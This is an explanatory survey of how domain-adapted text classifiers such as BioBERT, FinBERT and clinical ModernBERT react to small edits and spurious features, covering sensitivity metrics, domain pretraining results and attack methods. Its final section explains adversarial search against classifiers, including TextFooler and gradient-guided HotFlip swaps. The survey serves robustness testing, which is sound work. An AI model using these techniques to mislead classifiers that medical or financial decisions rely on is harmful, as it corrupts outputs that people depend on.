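# Sensitivity of domain-adapted text classifiers to small input changes and spurious features

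## Domain-adapted classifiers and how sensitivity is measured

A text classifier assigns each piece of text a label from a fixed list. A domain-adapted classifier uses a language model that was trained on text from one field, such as medical abstracts, clinical notes, court decisions or financial news, before it was trained to assign labels. These classifiers score well on ordinary test sets, but edits that a human reader would barely notice can change their output.

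Misspellings and synonyms can change the label that BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, gives a sentence. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) had it name the relation between the diseases and treatments in a sentence about a child who received antiepileptic drugs and a capsule of either placebo or methylphenidate. The correct label is "treatment only", since the sentence mentions no disease. After they misspelled four words, with errors such as "recieved" and "plaecbo", BioBERT's label changed to "none". In another example, a sentence from the background part of an abstract recommends immunization against several types of meningococcal bacteria. BioBERT labelled it "methods" after they replaced "strategy" with "approach" and "disease" with "illness", and made a few similar swaps.

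### From text to label

BioBERT is a transformer encoder. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. Its encoder half turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model first splits the text into subword tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position so that word order affects the output.

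The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, which computes a weighted sum over all positions in the text:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer computes a query, a key and a value (the rows of Q, K and V) from each token's current vector. A large product between one token's query and another token's key gives the second token a large weight in the first token's sum of values. The layer scales the products using d_k, the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large, and the softmax function then turns them into positive weights that add up to one. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Because every position draws on every other, changing one token can alter the vectors for the whole text by the final layer.

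BioBERT started out as BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Its pretraining needed no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A blank marker usually replaces the chosen token, but a random token replaces it in a tenth of cases and it stays unchanged in another tenth, because the texts the model processes later contain no blanks. BERT's pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Domain pretraining applies the same sort of procedure to unlabelled text from one field, either from scratch or as a second phase after general pretraining. It produces a specialist model, while a general model is pretrained only on broad text.

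Predicting missing words doesn't yet produce labels. For that, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. They place a special token at the front of each text and treat its final vector, C, as a summary of the whole. A new classification layer multiplies C by a matrix W with one row per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

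$$p=\text{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, in both the encoder and W, to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. The objective does not depend on why a label is correct, so the classifier can learn to use anything in the text that predicts the label, even if a doctor or an accountant would consider it irrelevant.

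A classifier's probabilities carry more information than its label. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a news sentence about a 20% fall in quarterly earnings, with probabilities of 0.85 for negative, 0.10 for neutral and 0.05 for positive. The score margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities, is 0.75. The label flips when an edit closes that gap and gives another label the highest probability. An edit that changed the top two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.45 would not flip the label, so a count of flips would miss it, even though the margin had fallen to 0.05.

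High confidence in a correct label does not guarantee that a classifier will keep that label after small changes to the input. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) shows a BERT classifier that gave 99.3% probability to the correct label, which was that one sentence follows from another. After a few word swaps, it gave 94.7% to "neutral". The swaps were clumsy, the worst being "incessant" for "continued", but a reader can still work out what the sentence means.

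Small domain-adapted classifiers still matter for accuracy on their own tasks, even though much larger general systems can now label text without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested versions of FinBERT, a specialist model for financial text, against two general systems, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On sentiment in analyst reports, FinBERT was right 93% of the time, Jev 79% and GPT-6 Luna 81%. FinBERT also led on the two other tasks for which it had a fine-tuned version. The same research group produced the FinBERT classifiers and the test sentences, which may slightly inflate FinBERT's scores.

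### Oversensitivity, undersensitivity and spurious features

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to text x, and O(x) for the correct label, as a competent reader would assign it. Take a text that the classifier gets right and make a small, deliberate change to it, a perturbation, which yields x′. The perturbation is label-preserving if O(x′) = O(x) and label-changing if it isn't. Two things can then go wrong:

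- **Oversensitivity:** the correct label is the same as before, but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- **Undersensitivity:** the correct label is now different, but f(x′) = f(x).

Papers use different names for over-sensitivity and over-stability. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems for over-sensitivity with "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases, and for over-stability with "Should-Change" edits, such as replacing "install" with "uninstall". Chen and colleagues call the corresponding examples "fickle" and "obstinate".

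BioBERT's reaction to the four misspellings is oversensitivity. With other edits, it can be harder to tell whether the label should stay the same. In a third example from Moradi and Samwald, replacing "acute" with "severe" in a sentence about a heart attack changes BioBERT's answer. That change may not be a mistake, because in medicine "acute" describes how suddenly a condition sets in and "severe" describes how bad it is.

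In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) tested FinBERT for undersensitivity. They took 317 news sentences that each contained a named company and a figure, and used a language model to replace the key term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "earnings" with "losses". FinBERT gave 288 of the altered sentences the same label as before. Treating all 288 as errors assumes that every swap changed the correct label, which is plausible where "earnings grew" becomes "losses grew" but less certain for a sentence with good news in a second clause.

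Sensitivity is not in itself a fault, because the correct label for some texts depends on a single word. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, a 2021 paper on how much a label depends on small parts of a text, includes the film review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". Replacing "funny" with "bleak" makes the review negative, so the label should change too.

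A spurious feature is something in the text that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that tags biomedical articles by study design, such as randomized trial or case report. The disease under study does not determine the design, but some diseases and designs tend to occur together. Although one article on anaesthesia for cataract surgery contained the words "prospective" and "randomized", the classifier gave "randomized controlled trial" a probability of only 0.452, too low to assign the label. A word-importance map put much of the weight on surgical and drug terms, but such maps are only suggestive. Stronger evidence that the classifier relied on topic is that it lost many correct labels when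 Ming and colleagues replaced the topical terms.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, and it can produce either failure. For example, a classifier that relies on the disease to predict the design may change its label when only the disease changes, or keep the same label when only the design changes.

A good result on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the others. A classifier that labelled every sentence "neutral" would never change its label under a harmless edit, but it would also miss every change of meaning. Real classifiers can drift in that direction. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs with random synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks, which look for a change of meaning that leaves the output unchanged, rose from 56% to 63%. Accuracy on unedited text stayed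 near 84%, so testing only accuracy and synonyms would have shown an improvement. These were general models, and the size of the effect may differ in specialist ones.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why making a classifier less sensitive to small edits can make it miss changes in meaning. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the correct label. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by a couple of letters but have opposite meanings, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. A classifier that keeps the same label for every edit up to a certain size will therefore mislabel some of the edited texts. The paper demonstrates the problem on images of handwritten digits. One model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images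 under any change below a set size. On images the researchers altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human labellers 12% of the time.

Synonym swaps and ordinary test accuracy can both miss shortcuts. If a classifier relies on the disease name, swapping synonyms elsewhere in the text won't reveal it. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't help much either, because test items usually come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works on them too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn that such accuracy often overestimates performance, and they propose CheckList, a set of separate behavioural tests. As the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes them, an invariance test applies label-preserving edits and checks that the output stays the same, while a directional test checks that the label changes in a particular way.

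### Counting the failures

Tests of oversensitivity often use three figures. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test items, and label-preserving perturbations cause it to mislabel 225 of those 900.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong: 225 out of 900, or 25%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all items that the classifier still gets right: 675 out of 1,000, or 67.5%. The absolute drop is the original accuracy minus the accuracy under attack: 90 minus 67.5, or 22.5 percentage points. Any two of the original accuracy, the success rate and the accuracy under attack give the third, since

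$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{original accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

The figures can rank two classifiers differently. Classifier A below is the one just described, and B is an invented rival.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edits | 900 | 700 |
| Of those, wrong afterwards | 225 | 140 |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy under attack | 67.5% | 56% |
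| Absolute drop | 22.5 points | 14 points |

B has the lower success rate and the smaller drop, but it still gets fewer items right after the edits. A drop needs to be read alongside the starting score, but Moradi and Samwald report only the drop, which averages 21 points for character edits and 18.9 for word edits.

Metric names also vary between papers. Cioboata and Bildea report an "attack success rate" of 90.85%, which is the share of labels that stayed the same after a change of meaning. This measures undersensitivity, the opposite of what the term usually refers to. The denominator is all 317 sentences, including any that FinBERT misclassified before the change.

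The equation above holds only if the tester edits just the items that the classifier originally got right. If the tester also edits the others, some become correct by chance, which hides part of the damage. In Ming and colleagues' test, the classifier found 65.8% of the correct labels on unedited articles. Under the heaviest edits it lost 25.41% of those hits, which should leave 49.1%, but it found 51.3%. The difference of about two points comes from labels it had missed before. Offsetting changes can be far larger. In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026), switching the language of the label descriptions changed 930 of one model's predictions. Of these, 682 became correct, 151 became wrong, and 97 went from one wrong label to another, so the change in accuracy reflects only the net gain of 531 correct predictions.

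### Random noise, worst-case search and new kinds of text

A success rate means little without an account of where the edits came from. In an average-case test, the tester draws edits at random, or by a fixed recipe, without consulting the classifier. In a worst-case test, the tester tries many allowed edits and counts the item as a failure if any of them works. With S(x) for the set of allowed edits of x, the two error rates are

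$$\text{average case: }\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\Pr_{x'\sim S(x)}\big[f(x')\neq O(x)\big]\qquad\quad\text{worst case: }\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq O(x)\big]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the label is wrong and zero otherwise.

Accuracy can be far higher under random changes than under a search for the most damaging change. If a classifier labels every sentence in a test set correctly, but two of the 100 possible letter swaps in each sentence flip its prediction, its accuracy would be about 98% with one random swap per sentence and zero with a search through all 100.

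Searching for the most damaging edits can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy even when few edits are allowed. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), one well-chosen swap of two characters per sentence cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typos do more damage in informative words than elsewhere, and a search can target those words. Whole-word substitutions cause a larger drop. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced about 17% of the words in film reviews with near-synonyms and cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, which works out to a success rate of about 87%. The 25.41% from Ming and colleagues does not show that the study-design classifier is more robust, because their edits followed a preset recipe and involved no search.

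The right test depends on who produces the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) objects that adversarial examples resemble "a very specific type of noise". An average-case test is more realistic for notes that a hurried nurse types. The worst case matters more when a company words its press releases with trading algorithms in mind, because it can try many versions. For image classifiers, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise that requires the right label under most perturbations instead of all.

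Neither test covers a shift in the kind of text a classifier receives, as when a hospital adopts one trained on another hospital's notes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) treats distribution shift separately from noise and adversarial changes. After a shift, the tester has no pairs of original and edited texts and so cannot count flips. The tester can only compare accuracy on the two collections, and a gap may come from unfamiliar vocabulary, a different mix of patients or different labelling habits. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension test, has separate subsets for distribution shift, oversensitivity and undersensitivity. Its baseline models' performance fell much more on new kinds of text and on undersensitivity than on paraphrased questions.

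## What pretraining on specialised text changes in a classifier

Domain pretraining usually repeats BERT's exercise of predicting hidden tokens, this time on text from one field. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, define the loss, the quantity that training lowers, as a sum with one term for each hidden token:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{1}{p_i(\theta)}$$

Here M is the set of hidden positions, and p_i(θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the original token at position i, given the text with all the hidden positions blanked out. A hidden token adds 0 to the loss if this probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true. If "denies" usually comes before "chest pain" in a hospital's notes, the model lowers its loss by assigning "denies" a high probability in that position.

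The symbol θ stands for all the model's parameters: a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the position vectors, and the weights in every layer. In the smaller BERT, the table holds about 23 million (30,000 × 768) of the 110 million parameters. Methods for building a specialist model differ in whether they keep the original vocabulary and in the parameter values from which training starts.

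### Routes to a specialist model

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) made *BioBERT* by copying every parameter from BERT and continuing to train on biomedical text. Version 1.1 was trained for a further million steps on abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, which took nearly 23 days on eight graphics processors. This continued pretraining can change every parameter, including the vectors in the token table, but not the list of tokens. They kept BERT's list so that the two models would stay compatible, and because any new word can be spelled out in fragments, as when "immunoglobulin" is split into seven.

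The extra training helped on most tasks. On one set of disease names, F1 rose from BERT's 85.6 to 89.7, and on relations between chemicals and proteins it rose from 73.7 to 76.5. (F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.) But on a set of only 355 gene–disease relations, F1 fell from 84.6 to 79.7.

Bio-ClinicalBERT, the model from *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), was pretrained further on about half a billion words of hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a critical-care database. Because it started from BioBERT's parameters, it still splits clinical terms using a vocabulary built from Wikipedia and books.

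Pretraining from scratch also replaces the vocabulary. A program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins fragments that often occur together in the new text, typically until it has about 30,000 tokens. BERT's token table doesn't match the new vocabulary, so every parameter is learned from scratch. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT this way on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. Only 42% of its tokens overlapped with BERT's. Across scientific tasks, SciBERT scored an average of 2.1 F1 points higher than BERT, but only 0.6 points higher than a version trained on the same papers with BERT's vocabulary. Even the 0.6 points may not be due to the vocabulary, because that version also started from BERT's parameters.

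*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) introduced PubMedBERT, which was pretrained only on PubMed abstracts. Its vocabulary includes "lymphoma" and "naloxone" as single tokens, while BERT splits them into "l-ym-ph-oma" and "na-lo-xon-e". Texts therefore take fewer tokens. The average item in a drug-interaction dataset takes 76 instead of 106.

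Gu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of starting with general text, using thirteen biomedical datasets and the same amount of computation for each model. Of the two models pretrained on general text first, BioBERT, which kept the old vocabulary, scored 80.3, and the one with a new vocabulary scored 80.0. PubMedBERT, which had the new vocabulary and no general text, scored 81.2. In this comparison, a new vocabulary made little difference unless the model also skipped general text. The advantage of skipping it is fragile, however, because about 0.7 of the 1.1 points between the two new-vocabulary models comes from a single question-answering set with 140 test items.

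The adaptation method that needs the least compute is further pretraining on the task's own training texts, with the labels removed. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) trained on these texts for 100 passes, hiding different words on each pass. As with BioBERT, training can change every parameter and leaves the token list fixed, but the text may amount to a few hundred documents.

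Herrewijnen and Craandijk (2023), in *Towards Meaningful Paragraph Embeddings for Data-Scarce Domains*, added 25 tokens, including "applicant", "prosecutor" and "detention", to the vocabulary of a multilingual BERT. Each new token needs a new row in the embedding table. They trained the model further for about 40 minutes on 85 megabytes of case facts from the European Court of Human Rights, then froze the encoder and used it in a classifier that predicts which articles were violated. This classifier did better on most articles than one built on the unadapted model, although both had low accuracy.

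### "Don't Stop Pretraining" and its control

Researchers had already built specialist models for single fields when Gururangan and colleagues tested whether specialised pretraining helps across fields. They started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had been pretrained on 160 gigabytes of varied text, so further pretraining might not have helped. They continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, for 12,500 steps each, then fine-tuned each resulting model on two classification tasks from its field.

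The study also included a control to check whether extra training on any text would help. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a model adapted to an unrelated field: reviews for the biomedical tasks, news for computer science, computer science for news, and biomedical papers for reviews. The scores below are F1, averaged over five runs.

| Task | RoBERTa | Own field | Unrelated field | Task's own text | Own field, then task's text |
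|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Role of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations in computer science abstracts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| News topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
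| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

Pretraining on text from a task's own field improved the score on seven of the eight tasks and made no difference on the eighth, news topic classification. Pretraining on text from an unrelated field lowered the score on five tasks, left it unchanged on one and raised it on both computer science tasks. The gains therefore depend on the subject of the text and do not come merely from longer training.

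The size of these gains is less certain. The citation task, which had the largest gain, has 139 test items, and RoBERTa's score on it without domain pretraining had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs. The partisan news task has 65 items in each of its test and development sets. Domain pretraining raised the test score by 1.6 points and lowered the development score by 4.9.

Domain pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. The gain was 0.4 points with about 180,000 labelled examples of sentence roles and 3.2 points with 500. A developer with few labels therefore has the most reason to use a specialist model, but also the fewest examples for correcting any flaws it acquired in pretraining.

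Pretraining on very narrow text can even reduce performance on a related task. Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the sentence-role texts and then fine-tuned it on chemical–protein relations. It scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 for the unadapted model, even though both datasets consist of biomedical abstracts.

### The clinical ModernBERT models

By 2025 the usual starting point for domain adaptation had become ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from late 2024. It can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT, and was pretrained on two trillion tokens. Two teams adapted it to medicine within a few months of each other.

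Lee, Wu and Chiang trained their Clinical ModernBERT on 13 billion tokens from about 40 million PubMed abstracts, discharge summaries and radiology reports from the newer MIMIC-IV, and medical codes paired with their descriptions. They masked medical terms preferentially and lowered the share of masked tokens from 30% to 15% during training. The adapted model beat ModernBERT in all their tests. F1 for naming medical entities in short texts rose from 51.7 to 76.6, while accuracy in classifying sentences from trial abstracts rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. BioBERT, then six years old, still had the best F1 on both tasks.

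Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, assembled a larger collection, with 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical articles and 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text from 20 datasets. They trained the model in two phases. The first used both kinds of text, for 160.5 billion tokens including repeats, with 30% of tokens hidden. The second used three passes over the clinical text alone, with 15% hidden. They included clinical text in the first phase so that the second would overwrite less of the biomedical knowledge. The clinical text is less varied than the number of datasets suggests, because the two MIMIC databases supply over 95% of its tokens.

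Sounack and colleagues then compared both adapted models with ModernBERT, using the smaller version of each. The first two tasks in the table involve classifying texts, and the others involve marking words within them. Each figure is the median F1 of five runs.

| Task | ModernBERT | BioClinical ModernBERT | Clinical ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 89.5 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
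| Conditions in patient notes | 48.4 | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| Changes in chest X-ray reports | 94.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| Social history | 53.1 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Identifying details | 78.3 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

BioClinical ModernBERT improved on its starting model on every task, but by only 0.4 points on chemical–protein relations. Its gain on patient notes was large, but the larger ModernBERT achieved a comparable gain without adaptation to medical text, scoring 58.3 on that task.

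Clinical ModernBERT scored lower than the model it was built from on three of the five tasks. Its score of 44.4 on identifying details such as names and dates is hard to attribute to training on hospital notes alone, because Bio-ClinicalBERT, also trained on de-identified MIMIC notes, scored 74.2. Sounack and colleagues found that the configuration in Clinical ModernBERT's released file specifies an ordinary BERT design with a longer input, and this mismatch may partly explain the low scores.

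Neither paper's main text reports a robustness test. The scores come from unedited text, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed or how often the models miss a change in meaning.

In a later comparison, ordinary continued pretraining raised average scores by two to three points. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT to biomedical text. Its average over 11 English tasks rose from 74.9 to 77.3 with 10 billion tokens of training text and to 77.7 with 50 billion. PubMedBERT scored 77.0 on the same tasks and still had the best scores for marking anatomical terms and diseases. On short texts full of technical names, PubMedBERT's specialised vocabulary from 2020 seems to help about as much as ModernBERT's newer design.

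### What changes inside the model

Domain pretraining gives technical terms more useful vectors. Lee, Wu and Chiang fed descriptions of diagnosis codes to ModernBERT and to their adapted model, then plotted the final vectors in two dimensions. ModernBERT's points for respiratory and circulatory diseases overlapped, while the adapted model's points formed separate groups that followed the chapters of the coding manual. The result is suggestive at best, because reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances and the pretraining text included the same codes and descriptions.

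Touchent and de la Clergerie measured the change layer by layer. They ran the same texts through two models and averaged each text's token vectors at a given layer, which gave one matrix per model, X and Y, with a row for each text. After centring the columns, they computed

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K^2)\,\text{tr}(L^2)}},\qquad K=XX^{T},\; L=YY^{T}$$

K contains the similarity between each pair of texts in one model, and L contains the same for the other model. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way, and 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated.

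Two French models trained on the same data with the same masked-word method, but with different random seeds, already differed by 0.50 on average, measured as 1 minus this value. Much of what pretraining changes is therefore arbitrary, and two specialist models with equal scores may react differently to the same edit.

Any further pretraining changed the middle and deep layers heavily. The early layers changed much more when the model spent a phase predicting each word from only the words before it, then returned to filling in blanks. That phase raised the average F1 on eight French tasks from 58.9 to 61.6, but freezing the first eight layers during it reduced the average to 59.3. Ordinary continued pretraining may therefore leave a specialised model's early processing of words closer to the general model's than its name suggests.

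The change in masked-word loss shows how much adaptation changes the model's predictions. Gururangan and colleagues measured RoBERTa's loss on unseen biomedical papers at 1.32 before adaptation and 0.99 after. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability RoBERTa assigned to the hidden token rose from about 27% to 37%. For computer science papers, it rose from about 20% to 26%. Adaptation to news brought no such improvement, since RoBERTa's original training data already included plenty of news, and the loss rose slightly from 1.08 to 1.16.

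Pretraining on specialised text also makes general text harder for the model to predict. On text similar to RoBERTa's original training data, the loss was 1.19 before adaptation, 1.33 after adaptation to news, 1.63 after biomedical papers, 1.82 after computer science papers and 2.07 after reviews. Adaptation to reviews therefore lowered the typical probability assigned to the correct token from about 30% to 13%. Gururangan and colleagues caution that such losses can be a noisy guide to how similar two fields are, and reviews are also much shorter than the other documents. The higher loss could mean that the model has lost knowledge of facts and grammar, or only that it has become less familiar with a style.

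Pretraining on specialised text can also lower task performance. *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training* (2020) reports that training a general model further on biomedical text made it better at finding drug and disease names but worse at finding names in ordinary news. Bio-ClinicalBERT did worse than BioBERT even on a task within medicine. In tests by Gu and colleagues, it scored 72.0 on chemical–protein relations, compared with 76.1 for BioBERT and 71.5 for BERT. The mixed first phase of BioClinical ModernBERT's training seems to have prevented most of this loss, as its score on the same task fell only from 90.2 to 89.9 during the clinical phase.

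Fine-tuning probably preserves much of what the encoder learned in pretraining. According to *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), fine-tuning mainly changes the top few layers, and sentences unlike the fine-tuning examples keep nearly the same vectors they had after pretraining. An edit that makes a sentence unlike those examples may therefore give it a vector close to the one the pretrained encoder would produce.

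### Competing predictions about robustness

The classification layer shows where these changes could matter. Write a for the label that the classifier gives to text x, b for a rival, and w_a and w_b for their rows in the matrix W. From the softmax formula,

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(w_a-w_b)\cdot C(x)$$

This is the score margin in another form. For the earnings sentence with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10 it equals about 2.1. An edit that turns x into x′ lets b overtake a only if

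$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot\big(C(x)-C(x')\big)>\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The left-hand side is how far the edit moves the summary vector C in the direction that affects the prediction, and the right-hand side is the margin. Domain pretraining can change both.

Better coverage of technical terms should make a classifier less oversensitive. If the vector for "naloxone" reflects thousands of sentences about overdoses, fine-tuning can separate the labels with fewer examples, and the margins should widen. Terms that appear in similar contexts, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", should also get similar vectors, so swapping them should barely change C. This argument applies only to correctly spelt terms, because a misspelling can break even a word with its own vocabulary entry into fragments.

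The same mechanism could make the classifier undersensitive. "Increased" and "decreased" also appear in similar contexts, as do "hypertension" and "hypotension". The masked-word loss penalises a model for confusing them when the context shows which is right, but in many sentences either would fit. Their vectors may therefore be close together, in which case an edit that reverses the meaning of a finding would move C too little to change the label.

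Pretraining on narrower text could also make a model rely more on stock phrases and local word associations. Clinical notes and court decisions repeat set phrases, and a model can predict most of such a phrase from the two or three words beside the blank. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale within words. When the procedure hides only part of a word, the model can infer it from the visible part. Hiding whole words instead raised PubMedBERT's average score from 79.6 to 81.2. The standard procedure does not hide whole phrases. A classifier built on such an encoder might rely on the usual wording, change its label when a writer paraphrases that wording, and keep its label when a "not" elsewhere in the sentence reverses the meaning.

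A model that has become worse at predicting general English may also react more strongly when an edit replaces one everyday word with another, like the swap of "strategy" for "approach" that helped to mislead BioBERT. Specialised text contains some unwanted associations as well. Herrewijnen and Craandijk warn that pretraining on such text may introduce bias if it misrepresents groups of people, for example by containing far more men than women.

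Higher F1 on unedited text is consistent with either prediction, because the test items share stock phrases with the training text. A model therefore scores better whether it has learned what the terms mean or only which words usually surround them.

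## How perturbations are generated and checked

To find out what a classifier relies on, testers edit the text and see whether the label changes. They can write the edits in advance, or run a program that searches for edits that make the classifier mislabel the text. Researchers call such a program an attack, even when its only purpose is testing.

### Goal, edits, constraints and search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate what an attack has to achieve from the way it looks for a solution. With T(x) for all the texts that the allowed edits can produce from x, the task is to

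$$\text{find } x'\in T(x)\ \text{ such that }\ G(f,x')\ \text{ and }\ C_1(x,x'),\dots,C_n(x,x')\ \text{ all hold}$$

G is the goal, which is usually to make the classifier output any wrong label. A targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, such as "positive" for a negative earnings report. Each C is a constraint that compares the edited text with the original. The search method determines which edits to try and in what order.

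Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on edits into four kinds: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, leaving most of the characters in place, and not looking suspicious to a reader. An attack may need to meet only some of these. For example, bad grammar is acceptable in spam but not in plagiarized text.

To measure oversensitivity, a perturbation must leave the correct label unchanged, which none of these constraints quite requires. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern English from Shakespeare's. Conversely, changing the disease in a trial abstract alters the meaning but not the correct label if the task is to classify study design. Attacks use similarity of meaning as a proxy because a program can estimate it, whereas only a competent reader can supply the correct label.

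An attack can succeed more often because its constraints are looser, even if its search method is no better. TextFooler, the near-synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, had a higher published success rate than an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm to recombine edited sentences. Morris and colleagues ran both searches against a BERT classifier of film reviews under TextFooler's constraints. The older search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1%), but it needed 3,226 queries to the classifier per review, against TextFooler's 77. TextFooler's published lead came from its more lenient rules about which words count as similar.

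### Searching with gradients: HotFlip

The search also depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each input vector. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the output, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label.

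Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to avoid trying every possible swap. Take the classifier's loss on one text, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. Let g_i be the gradient of L with respect to the input vector at position i. Replacing token a with token b at that position moves the vector from e_a to e_b, so to a first approximation the loss changes by

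$$L(x_{i:\,a\to b})-L(x)\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this as the difference between two derivatives, one for each token's entry in a one-hot vector. The two forms are equal by the chain rule.

For example, suppose e_a = (0.1, 0.3), e_b = (0.4, 0.1) and g_i = (2, −1). The estimated rise in the loss is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.8. A rise of that size multiplies the probability of the correct label by about 0.45, which would take it from 0.90 to 0.40 and probably change the predicted label.

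A sentence of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 1.2 million single swaps, and checking each one directly would take 1.2 million runs of the classifier. HotFlip needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, then scores every swap by multiplication. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising edited texts at each step, recomputes their gradients and adds another swap to each.

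The estimate is reliable only for small moves, and a word swap is a jump from one vector to another, so the tester has to run the best candidates through the classifier to see whether the label changes. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) replaced the word with a blank marker before taking the gradient, and found more label-flipping swaps in the same computing time than when they started from the original word.

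Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a character-level news classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. The attack succeeded on 98% of the items the classifier had labelled correctly. People could still read the altered text, and the median accuracy of human labellers fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

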